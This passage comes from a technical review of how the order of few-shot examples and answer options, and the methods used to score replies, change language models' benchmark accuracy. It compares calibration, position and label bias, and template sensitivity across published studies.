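Of the three biases, only recency bias depends directly on order, but the other two can strengthen or cancel it. If the wording of a prompt already makes a model lean towards "negative", a final negative example will strengthen that lean and a final positive one may correct it. An interaction like this could explain the two-example result, and also why models with different leanings do best with different orders.

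### Calibration with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases together mostly shift the probabilities of all answers in one direction. They estimate this shift by keeping the examples and replacing the new question with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label the same probability. The correction, called contextual calibration, is

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\hat{\mathbf{p}} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{W} = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\mathrm{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{0}$$

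where $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ holds the label probabilities for the real question and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\mathrm{cf}}$ those for the content-free input. In practice this means dividing each label's probability by its content-free probability and choosing the label with the largest result. The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing which is largest.

With one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. Suppose it then rates a real review 55% positive:

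| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second row divided by the first | 0.89 | 1.18 |

Calibration changes the answer from "positive" to "negative", because a review now has to score above 61.8% instead of 50% to count as positive. With two labels, calibration only moves this threshold, so it can't change which of two reviews the model rates as more positive.

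In tests with five sets of four examples, moving the threshold raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation between sets from 10.9 to 1.3 points. In these cases the models had much of the information they needed, but the biases kept them from using it well.

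But the threshold doesn't explain everything. When Lu and colleagues calibrated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, accuracy rose but still varied widely between prompts. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, found that calibrating a smaller GPT-2 on AG News increased the standard deviation between example sets from 9.3 to 12.0 points, although it more than halved that of a GPT-3 model. Either "N/A" gives a poor estimate of the shift for some prompts, or the examples also change how the model ranks one question against another. (The section on attempts to remove the effect compares calibration with other remedies.)

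### Order compared with the choice of examples

A bad result could also come from a bad set of examples. Zhang and colleagues drew 30 sets of four examples and, for each set, used whichever of the 24 possible orders scored best on 100 separate questions. GPT-2's accuracy on AG News still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% across the sets, so reordering could not fix the worst sets.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured both effects in newer models. They tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano on classification, general knowledge and mathematics. For each test they drew ten sets of 8 to 28 examples and tried each set in ten orders. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, the two effects are

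$$\text{order} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{std}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,10}), \qquad \text{selection} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{std}(a_{1,j}, \dots, a_{10,j})$$

Different sets contain different examples, so using the same order for all of them requires a convention. Li and colleagues sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same shuffle to each sorted list. In classification, all sets under order $j$ therefore have the same sequence of labels.

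The average order effect was 1.97 percentage points and the average selection effect was 2.25. An order effect of 2 points means the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about 6 points. That is much less than the swings found in 2021, though the newer tests also used more examples. The two effects were nearly equal in classification. In mathematics, selection mattered more than order, with effects of 2.20 and 1.39 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered more than selection, with effects of 2.34 and 1.98 points.

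Li and colleagues conclude that order can matter as much as selection, but their two measures overlap. If no set or order is better than any other on average, and scores depend only on how a particular set interacts with a particular order, both formulas give the same number. Near-equality therefore suggests that few sets are good in every order, but it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from order and how much from selection.

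Some of the variation is also noise, because even when answers are as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the changes rarely cancel exactly. Each score comes from 500 questions, so if 40% of the answers switched between right and wrong from one order to the next, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 2 points, which is as large as the whole effect.

To check whether the differences were only noise, their second experiment tried 128 orders on up to 1,000 development questions, chose the best, and tested it on 500 others. If they were noise, the chosen order would do no better than average on the new questions. On DBPedia, the encyclopedia test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.6% on average and 63.7% with the chosen orders. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, from 58.9% to 61.3%, and for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model it was only from 13.5% to 13.8%.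 So some orders really are better than others, but how much better depends heavily on the model and the test.

The best shuffle for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH, a set of competition problems, and vice versa. This is unsurprising because a shuffle only specifies where to put, say, the third example in alphabetical order, which has nothing in common with the third example in another dataset.

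Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether one example works better than none depends strongly on the example, and that advice on how many to use doesn't always hold when the examples or their order change.

### Moving the whole block of examples

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in a fixed order and moved them as a block. Chat models take a system prompt, which holds general instructions, and then a user message. The researchers put the examples at the start or end of the system prompt, or before or after the question in the user message. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

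Moving the few-shot examples from their usual place, just before the question, changed up to 45.5% of answers on AG News for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B. Its accuracy was 76% with the examples at the very start of the prompt, 69% with them in the usual place and 56% with them after the question.

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that placing examples early in the prompt works best on average, though not for every model and task. Their MMLU results support only placing examples somewhere before the question. Average accuracy was between 68.7% and 69.5% in the three positions before the question, with no significant differences among them, and 45.2% in the position after it. The largest models changed little when the examples came after the question, with Llama-3-70B falling from 81% to 77% and Qwen-72B rising from 81% to 82%.

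Putting the examples last may cause a different kind of failure from reordering them. One 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93% to 5% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably replied in a form that the software could not read, or responded to the examples instead of the question. The flips on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, are also hard to interpret, because all the models scored between 29% and 36%, about what guessing among three labels would give.

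### Hundreds of examples

Neither 2021 study found that adding examples reliably reduced the order effect, but their models could take only short prompts. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used models that can read more than 1,000 examples at once. They shuffled the examples three times and measured the share of answers that changed. On all five of their classification tests, that share was less than half as large with 1,000 examples as with 10.

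Part of this drop could come from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for flips. For one version of Llama-2, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 37 points on average. Random shuffles of a long list are also more alike than those of a short one. A shuffle of four examples can easily end with two of the same label, while a shuffle of 1,000 mixes the labels throughout.

Grouping the examples by label removes this mixture, and it does more harm as the number of examples grows. On a test with 151 kinds of customer request, grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered the score of another version of Llama-2 by 25.7 points. Grouping made little difference when there were few examples, because most labels appeared at most once. Using many examples therefore protects against an unlucky shuffle, but not against a systematic order such as a file sorted by category.

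Bertsch and colleagues also let each example attend only to nearby examples, while the question could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the model mainly looks up relevant examples instead of building up a rule across the whole list. That would help explain why randomly shuffling the examples matters less.

Worked solutions may behave differently. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, gave models up to 128 mathematics problems with full solutions and report that the order effect grows with the number of examples. These are the standard deviations, in points, over five random orders in their follow-up test:

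| Model | Task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and a standard deviation estimated from five orders is uncertain by about a third. It is safer to conclude that more worked solutions didn't reliably reduce the effect.

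Chung and colleagues also compared two deliberate orders of the same examples. Both kept similar problems close together, but the subject changed gradually in one and kept turning back sharply in the other. With 16 geometry examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, scored 80.4% with the gradual order and 72.7% with the other. With 128 examples, the gap shrank to 0.6 points, the opposite of the reported trend. In number theory, the gap grew from 2.4 points to 3.2.

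### Is recency a sensible habit?

In ordinary text, the last few sentences are usually more useful for predicting the next one than a passage several pages back, because topics change and corrections replace earlier statements. A model trained to predict text can therefore do better by giving recent words more weight. Lists also often have an order. Nothing in the prompts indicates that the examples are in random order, so two positive reviews followed by two negative ones could be part of a sorted list, and another negative review is then a reasonable guess.

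The results with many examples fit this account. Shuffling matters less in a long, well-mixed list, where the examples are good evidence that the last label does not predict the next. Accuracy falls when a long list is grouped by label, and that order is good evidence that the next item belongs with the last group. But this is only a possible reading, because Bertsch and colleagues do not report whether the wrong answers tended to be the last group's label.

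Even if this bias is reasonable in ordinary text, GPT-3 gave it far too much weight compared with the review itself. An expectation about the next label should decide doubtful cases but give way when a review is clearly positive. After three positive examples and one negative, GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time on a test where half the reviews were positive, so it must have called most of the positive reviews negative. Yet for another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that just moving the threshold to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

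The tendency to repeat the labels of the most recent examples can't explain all order effects. Mathematics problems have no small set of labels to repeat, but GPT-5.2 still gained almost 8 points from a better order of 16 examples. A gradual order might help a human student too, for reasons unrelated to which example came last.

The design of the models may contribute as well. Most language models read from left to right, so they process each example using only the ones before it. Prefix models can use the whole prompt when processing any part of it. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, found that left-to-right models are more sensitive to example order than prefix models, and they attribute this to the models' inability to use later examples when processing earlier ones. If they are right, habits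 learned from text are not the only cause. Existing models usually differ in training as well as design, so researchers would have to train both designs on the same text to separate the two causes.

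## Experiments on the order of answer options

Reordering the answer options can directly favour one answer over another, because the options are the possible answers, whereas few-shot examples are context for an answer. Two research groups measured this effect in 2023 and reported very different sizes, largely because they measured different things.

### Gaps of 13 to 74 points

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five benchmarks with three to five options per question. The table gives accuracies in percent for prompts without few-shot examples.

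| Test | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, lowest to highest | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3 | 71.7 to 94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 to 91.4 |
| Logical deduction | 92.3 | 84.2 to 97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6 to 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0 | 27.0 to 80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 to 72.0 |
| High school chemistry | 71.9 | 48.3 to 90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3 to 82.8 |
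| Professional law | 66.1 | 53.4 to 78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 to 74.3 |

These gaps are larger than performance spreads because the researchers picked the best and worst order separately for each question, using the right answer. The highest figure is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one order, and the lowest, worst-case accuracy, is the share it gets right in every order. The gap is the share of questions where whether the model answers correctly depends on the order.

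A model that guesses at random among four options scores about 25% in any order, so its performance spread is close to zero. But over all 24 orders, it would get nearly every question right at least once and wrong at least once, so the gap between its accuracy with the best order for each question and with the worst would be almost 100 points. InstructGPT's 33% on abstract algebra is not far above guessing, so its 70-point gap there is less surprising than it looks.

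Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and also favours certain positions. Some of their evidence is weak. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders is larger on tests with more errors, but this is partly to be expected, because a question can add to the gap only if the model gets it wrong in some order. When asked whether more than one option was highly probable, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, but the paper gives no comparable figure for the stable questions.

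Their experiments with the top two options are more informative. They had each model rank the options and then deleted all but its top two. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed on CommonsenseQA (84.2%) or professional law (65.3%), although it fell to 65.5% in chemistry. The weaker options therefore contribute little to most errors. Moving only the top two, usually to opposite ends of the list, reproduced 20% to 72% of the original gap. Fixing the top two in adjacent positions and reordering the rest reproduced 1% to 38%.

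*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* also reports that models, including those that take images, remain sensitive to the order of answer options after several wrong options are removed.

### Is it the letter or the place?

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, applied one rule to the whole test. They moved every correct answer to A, ran MMLU, and then did the same for B, C and D. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

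| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

An ordinary shuffle changes scores much less, because it spreads the correct answers over all four places and the preferences largely cancel. But the test shows which options a model favours, such as A for LLaMA-30B and D for Falcon-40B-Instruct. Each model's preferences were fairly similar across subjects, but they often differed between models from the same family.

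Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether models prefer certain option letters or certain positions. They measured unevenness by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is at A, B, C and D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. Before the experiments, this was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

The first shuffled the letters and left the options where they were:

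```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
C. Iron
A. Mercury
D. Copper
B. Tin
Answer:
```

Since any letter can now appear in any position, a preference for a position no longer favours a particular letter. If accuracy still varies between letters, the cause is label bias. For GPT-3.5, the unevenness was 5.1 points, almost as large as before.

The second experiment removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option. Any remaining unevenness had to come from the options' positions, and it was only 1.0 point. For open models, the researchers compared the likelihoods of the option texts, adjusted for length. On MMLU without examples in the prompt, removing the letters reduced the unevenness in 18 of 20 models, and the average reduction across all 20 was 6.4 points. The unevenness rose in LLaMA-2-13B (from 7.5 to 9.6) and LLaMA-2-70B (from 4.1 to 4.9), and barely changed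 in Falcon-40B.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that label bias is the larger cause and that position bias is irregular and depends on the model. The first experiment is good evidence that GPT-3.5 has a label bias, but they sorted its results only by letter, so the results don't show how strongly the same model preferred certain positions. The second experiment also changes the form of the answer, since the model has to produce a whole option instead of one letter, and some of the improvement could come from that change.

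### Hiding the question

A 2026 study of legal questions reached the opposite ranking. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used a bank of 11,990 four-option questions for candidate judges in Ukraine. The study asked how often models can find the correct answer when they see only the options, so it had to separate recognition of the content from a habit of picking one slot. (A slot here means a place together with its usual label.)

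A model that favors one answer position can score above chance without using the content of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B picked A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct on 29.0% of them. If its picks were unrelated to the content, its A picks would be correct on 0.92 × 29.0%, or 26.7%, of all questions, and its few other picks would raise its score to 28.7%. It scored 29.2%, so using the content added almost nothing.

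To remove the habit from the score, Ovcharov placed the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn, on 400 questions that had survived an earlier filter against guessable options. Let $q_j$ be the share of questions on which a model picks slot $j$. If the content plays no part in its choice, the model is right exactly when the correct answer happens to be in the slot it picks, so its accuracy with the answer in slot $j$ is $q_j$. It always picks one of the slots, and therefore

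$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer in slot } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

For example, suppose a model picks A, B, C and D at rates of 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%, regardless of the options' content. If the correct answer is in a different position in each of the four runs, the model's accuracies match those rates. Because the rates add up to 100%, the average accuracy is 25%, which is chance. The same is true of any fixed preference for certain letters, so any average accuracy above 25% has to come from the model's use of content.

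| Model | Accuracy in best slot minus worst | Sum of four accuracies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% |

Nova Pro's average is within the margin of error of 25%. Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot on 7.7% of occasions and the last on 45.0%, and its accuracy was 12.2% with the answer first and 65.0% with the answer last. In both slots it did better than its habit alone would have, by 4.5 and 20 points. GPT-5.6 got the most from the content and had almost no slot preference. (The test is less conclusive in the other direction. A sum of one could also mean that the content misled the model as often as it helped.)

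Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. With Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and digits, Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time, so its tendency to avoid that slot does not depend on the letter A. The labels had a larger effect on the last slot, which it picked 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time. Ovcharov concludes that the bias on these questions comes mainly from position and only secondarily from labels.

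This rules out a bias tied to one particular letter, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of an option's label from that of its position. All three sets of labels stayed in their normal sequence, so a model that avoids whichever label starts a sequence would behave the same as one that avoids the first position. Distinguishing the two requires shuffling the labels, as Zheng and colleagues did.

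The two studies also differ in almost every other way. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2023 with the question included, while Ovcharov tested much newer models with the question hidden. Both conclusions could be right for the models tested.

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, measured both biases at once in Laya, an unusual model with 421 million parameters that scores each option instead of writing text. They gave it options with identical descriptions and assigned letters to places at random, so that only the letter and the place could affect the scores. With 12 options, the most favoured place received an average probability of 18% and the least favoured 4%, compared with 8.3% if all were equal.

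They summarized the unevenness as half the sum of the absolute differences from equal shares, which is 0 for a model without preferences:

| Number of options | Unevenness between places | Unevenness between letters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

A single model can be biased toward both certain positions and certain letters, and which bias is larger can depend on the number of options. When Khan and L retrained Laya with a layout that hides the order of the options, its position bias nearly vanished but some letter bias remained.

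Models also tend to avoid certain labels when questions have several correct answers. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, found that even the Gemini model with the least bias missed correct options labelled M 6.3 points more often than other correct options. M is always the thirteenth option, so either the letter or its position could again be the cause.

### Nonsense questions

Few-shot examples can create a new preference. Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B avoided option C when given no examples and favoured it when given five. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested this with 1,000 questions that have no right answer. Each question is a string of random English words followed by four options, also made of random words. They marked one option per question as correct at random.

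In one experiment, 13 open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, received five solved examples and then a nonsense question. In each run, the correct answer was in the same position in every example and in the test question. A model could score 100% just by following this pattern.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-8B nearly did, averaging 95.4% and 95.2%. The lowest average was 40.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS wrote out its reasoning and referred to the answers in the examples. Other models, such as Qwen3-8B, used the pattern without mentioning it.

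The paper is inconsistent about its control condition, in which the answers stay in their original random slots. The text gives about 25% for every model, but the results column for the original order goes up to 99.4%. No model could score that high on randomly chosen answers, so the text is probably right. The averages in that table also match four runs instead of five, which suggests that the column actually holds one of the runs with a fixed slot.

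Copying the slot can be reasonable when the question is meaningless. A person who had just seen five examples with C as the answer might well choose C too. It is a problem when it affects questions that do have an answer, and Nowak and colleagues found signs of that. On CommonsenseQA, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% with the answers in their original slots and up to 94.4% when the correct answers to the examples and the question were all in the same slot.

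They also tried to separate the effects of two things that Zheng and colleagues had changed together, the option letters and the form of the answer. They either kept the letters or replaced them with dashes, and asked for either a letter or the full text of the option. Asking for the full text reduced the copying more than removing the letters did, and doing both reduced it most. With both changes, GPT-OSS averaged 54.0%, and several models came close to 25%. The larger effect of asking for the full text supports the suspicion that part of the earlier improvement came from the form of the answer. The support is indirect because copying a pattern from examples may not work like a built-in preference for a letter.

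### The original order of MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Nowak and colleagues tested 13 models on it in its original order, then ten more times with all the correct answers in a different slot each time. When the models answered with letters, 7 of the 13 scored highest on the original order. When dashes replaced the letters and the models answered with the full text of an option, 10 did. If order made no difference, only about one of the 13 would be expected to score highest on the original.

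Some models scored much lower when the answer options were reordered. With letter labels, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58.5% in the original order and averaged 41.7% across the changed orders. Ministral-3-8B fell from 42.0% to 22.7%.

A simple preference for some slots can't explain this result, which Nowak and colleagues attribute to a reliance on position. The original test has correct answers in many slots, so a model with such a preference should score a weighted average of its accuracies in the ten moved runs, which can't exceed the highest of them. GPT-3.5 fits this pattern on MMLU, where its original score of 67.2% lies between its scores for the worst and best slots. But 7 models on MMLU-Pro scored higher on the original test than in any of the ten moved runs.

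Something else must favour the original order. The models may have partly memorised the published questions during training, with the options in their original order. The original lists may also be easier to read, for example when numbers are in ascending order. The new positions of the answers in the few-shot examples are a less likely cause, since having those answers in the same position as the test question's answer should help. Comparing original and shuffled orders on questions written after the models' training would help to test the first explanation.

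### Unstable answers and wrong answers

Khan and L also tested Laya on 951 ordinary questions with 3, 5 or 12 options. They used every rotation of the 3- and 5-option lists and six random orders of the 12-option lists. Laya changed its answer on 245 questions, a flip rate of 25.8%. Averaged over the orders, it was right 41.6% of the time on those questions and 78.6% on the rest.

Part of this difference is automatic. If a model's answer to a question changes across the three orders, at most two of its answers can be correct, so its accuracy on such questions can't exceed 67%. Laya's accuracy on them was 41.6%, well below that limit, so it was often wrong in at least two of the three orders.

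However, stable answers are not always correct. Based on these figures, Laya gave the same wrong answer in every order on about 150 questions, or one in five of the stable ones. These questions account for about half of its errors, and the unstable questions account for the rest.

Laya's confidence predicted flips fairly well. When Khan and L divided the questions into thirds by confidence, the flip rates were 54% in the lowest third, 16% in the middle and 8% in the highest.

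These flip rates are weak evidence about large language models. On three of the question sets, Google's much larger Gemma 4 31B, which does write text, changed its answer on at most 2.4% of questions. Those sets were easy for it, with average accuracies of at least 96.6%. A language model had also written the questions and removed those it labelled differently on two attempts, which probably eliminated many borderline questions.

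### How many orders to test

A tester who tries only two orders will miss many unstable questions. Khan and L measured how many of Laya's unstable questions a smaller test would have found:

| Options per question | Orders in the full test | Found with two orders | Found with four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77% | not applicable |
| 5 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 12 | 6 | 48% | 82% |

These percentages count only the questions that flipped in the full test. For 12 options, that test covered six of about 479 million possible orders. When Khan and L tried 24 random orders on the same 12-option questions, the flip rate rose from 26.7% to 35.2%. Based on that higher rate, testing two orders would find little more than a third of the unstable questions.

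Rotating the answer options preserves which option follows which, except where the end of the list wraps around to the start. A test that uses only rotations could therefore miss a change in the model's answer that depends on two options being next to each other.

### A margin account

A simple model of the choice helps to connect these findings. It is an illustration, not a description of what happens inside a language model. Suppose each option $i$ has a score

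$$s_i = e_i + b_{\mathrm{slot}(i)}$$

where $e_i$ is the evidence from the content and $b_{\mathrm{slot}(i)}$ is a fixed bonus for the slot where the option stands. The model picks the option with the highest score. A rival then beats the right option only if its slot gives it a large enough advantage:

$$b_{\mathrm{slot(rival)}} - b_{\mathrm{slot(right)}} > e_{\mathrm{right}} - e_{\mathrm{rival}}$$

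In a hypothetical question, the evidence is 1.5 for the right option, 1.2 for one wrong option and 0 for the other two. The bonuses are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C and D.

| Slot | Bonus | First order | Score | Second order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | right option | **2.1** | rival | **1.8** |
| B | 0.2 | rival | 1.4 | right option | 1.7 |
| C | 0 | third option | 0 | third option | 0 |
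| D | 0 | fourth option | 0 | fourth option | 0 |

The model is right in the first order and wrong in the second. The evidence for the right option exceeds the evidence for the rival by only 0.3, so the rival wins only when it is listed at A, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders. Two orders picked at random would produce one right and one wrong answer only 39% of the time. If the evidence for the right option were 3.2, the gap would be 2.0, which is too large for any position to offset, and the model would give the same answer in all 24 orders.

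This account explains why flips are concentrated on questions where Laya had low confidence, and why those questions are answered wrong more often. It also explains why deleting the weakest options changed little for GPT-4, which would not have chosen them anyway. PriDe, a correction that Zheng and colleagues developed, makes nearly the same assumption, that a model has a separate preference for each slot. It mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, usually to one of the model's original top two.

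The hidden-question results also fit this account. Without the question, there is little evidence for any option, so even a modest bonus can decide the choice, and Sonnet 4.6's accuracy varied by 52.8 points between slots. The account predicts a much smaller range when the question is visible, but Ovcharov did not run the four-slot test with the question visible. The nonsense questions provide no evidence for any option, and the bonus seems to come from the examples.

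Other findings don't fit a fixed bonus. One is the original-order advantage on MMLU-Pro, for the reason already given. Another comes from two retrained versions of Laya, only one of which was trained with shuffled options. When all the options were identical, the version trained with shuffling had the stronger slot preference. With 12 options, its most likely slot was 2.2 times as likely as its least likely, compared with 1.4 times for the other version. But on real 12-option questions it flipped less often (5.9% of questions, compared with 9.6%), and the two versions were about equally accurate. With a fixed bonus, the version with the stronger slot preference would normally flip more often.

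When Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over rotations of the options, some high-confidence answers also changed. The bonus for a position may therefore depend on the question or on the neighbouring options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had already suggested that the favoured position varies from question to question. But if the bonus can differ for every question, the account can fit almost any result, so it predicts very little.

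## How much of the effect comes from the scoring method

Every accuracy and flip rate in the earlier sections depends on software that turns a model's output into a recorded choice. Some researchers argue that errors at this step account for much of the reported sensitivity.

### A right answer in the wrong form

Here is the earlier question with numbers in place of letters:

```
Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
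(1) Iron
(2) Mercury
(3) Copper
(4) Tin
Answer:
```

Suppose the model gives the opening bracket a probability of 0.9 as the next token and goes on to write "(2)". The letters A and B get 0.004 and 0.003, and C and D get less. With lettered options, the same model writes "B". If the tester forgot to change the expected answer from B to 2, three scoring methods would give these results:

| Scoring method | Lettered prompt | Numbered prompt |
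|---|---|---|
| Search the reply for a letter from A to D | right | wrong (no letter found) |
| Compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D | right | wrong (A is highest) |
| Ask a second model whether the reply means mercury | right | right |

The model picked mercury both times. The likelihood result is the more misleading error because it looks like an ordinary wrong answer, even though it was based on four probabilities that were all close to zero.

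Careful testers change the expected label along with the format, and few-shot examples show the model what form its answer should take, so this scoring problem should be worst in prompts without examples. But examples can also cause it, as they probably did when GPT-4o's scores fell with a question mark as the separator.

The rule for extracting an answer from a reply can greatly change the score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same set of replies and counted 1,159, 1,192 and 720 correct answers. The lowest count came from a loose rule that sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the model's working. Newer models are also affected. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test of linguistic reasoning, better parsing raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 without any change to its replies.

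### Twelve templates and a model judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the argument on seven models that are now old. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were small commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six tests, with twelve prompt templates for each, but left Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral out of the NarrativeQA test because its stories were too long for those models.

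They scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method used likelihood scoring on the three multiple-choice tests, for the open models only, and fixed rules for comparing answers on two of the other tests. The alternative used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched.

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Its average accuracy with the judge was 90.3%. All seven models had standard deviations of 2 points or less with the judge.

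The templates may explain why likelihood scoring did so badly. Four of the twelve number the options instead of lettering them, and several tell the model to begin with words such as "The answer is". A model that follows these templates will give a bare letter a low probability as its first token. Mismatched labels alone could produce an effect of about this size. A model that scored 90% with the eight lettered templates and 25%, the rate of guessing, with the four numbered ones would have a standard deviation of 31 points. This is only an inference, but if it is right, the 28 points come mostly from the scoring method.

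Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. A value of 1 means every template gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The middle columns below compare the same models under both scoring methods. The last column comes from a check in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per test.

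| Test | Rank agreement, conventional scoring | Rank agreement, model judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

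ARC-Challenge shows the largest improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, the four open models' ranks agreed only moderately even when the judge scored the answers. MATH barely improved because its fixed rules already use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. So a rule that recognises equivalent answers can work as well as a model judge.

The same pattern appeared in two older models. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge replaced conventional scoring. If a comparison uses likelihood scoring for old models and written answers for new ones, the new models could therefore seem less sensitive only because the scoring method changed.

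However, the study's multiple-choice templates vary the wording of the instruction and the style of the labels together, and they never reorder the options. They also contain no few-shot examples, so the results don't show how changing the separator between examples or their order would affect a judge's scoring.

### Steady averages, changing answers

The human check does not fully support Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Across all six tests, only 73% of questions kept the same result under every template. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 24 of the 50 questions.

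Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average hardly moved, the result changed on 7 of the 50. The gains and losses must have nearly cancelled. These figures are also a lower limit on the share of answers that changed, because a switch from one wrong option to another leaves the result the same. (On MATH, the templates came with different few-shot examples, so some of those changes have another cause.)

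Hanna and Feng found a similar split between the two kinds of measure when they reordered options. One Llama model had a flip rate of 55% when it answered directly and 53% in a condition with reasoning, a difference within the margin of error. But it favoured particular letters less in the condition with reasoning, where the unevenness of its accuracy between letters fell from 5.6 points to 0.8.

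Better scoring therefore removed most of the variation in average accuracy on these tests, but many individual answers still depended on the template.

### Written answers under reordering

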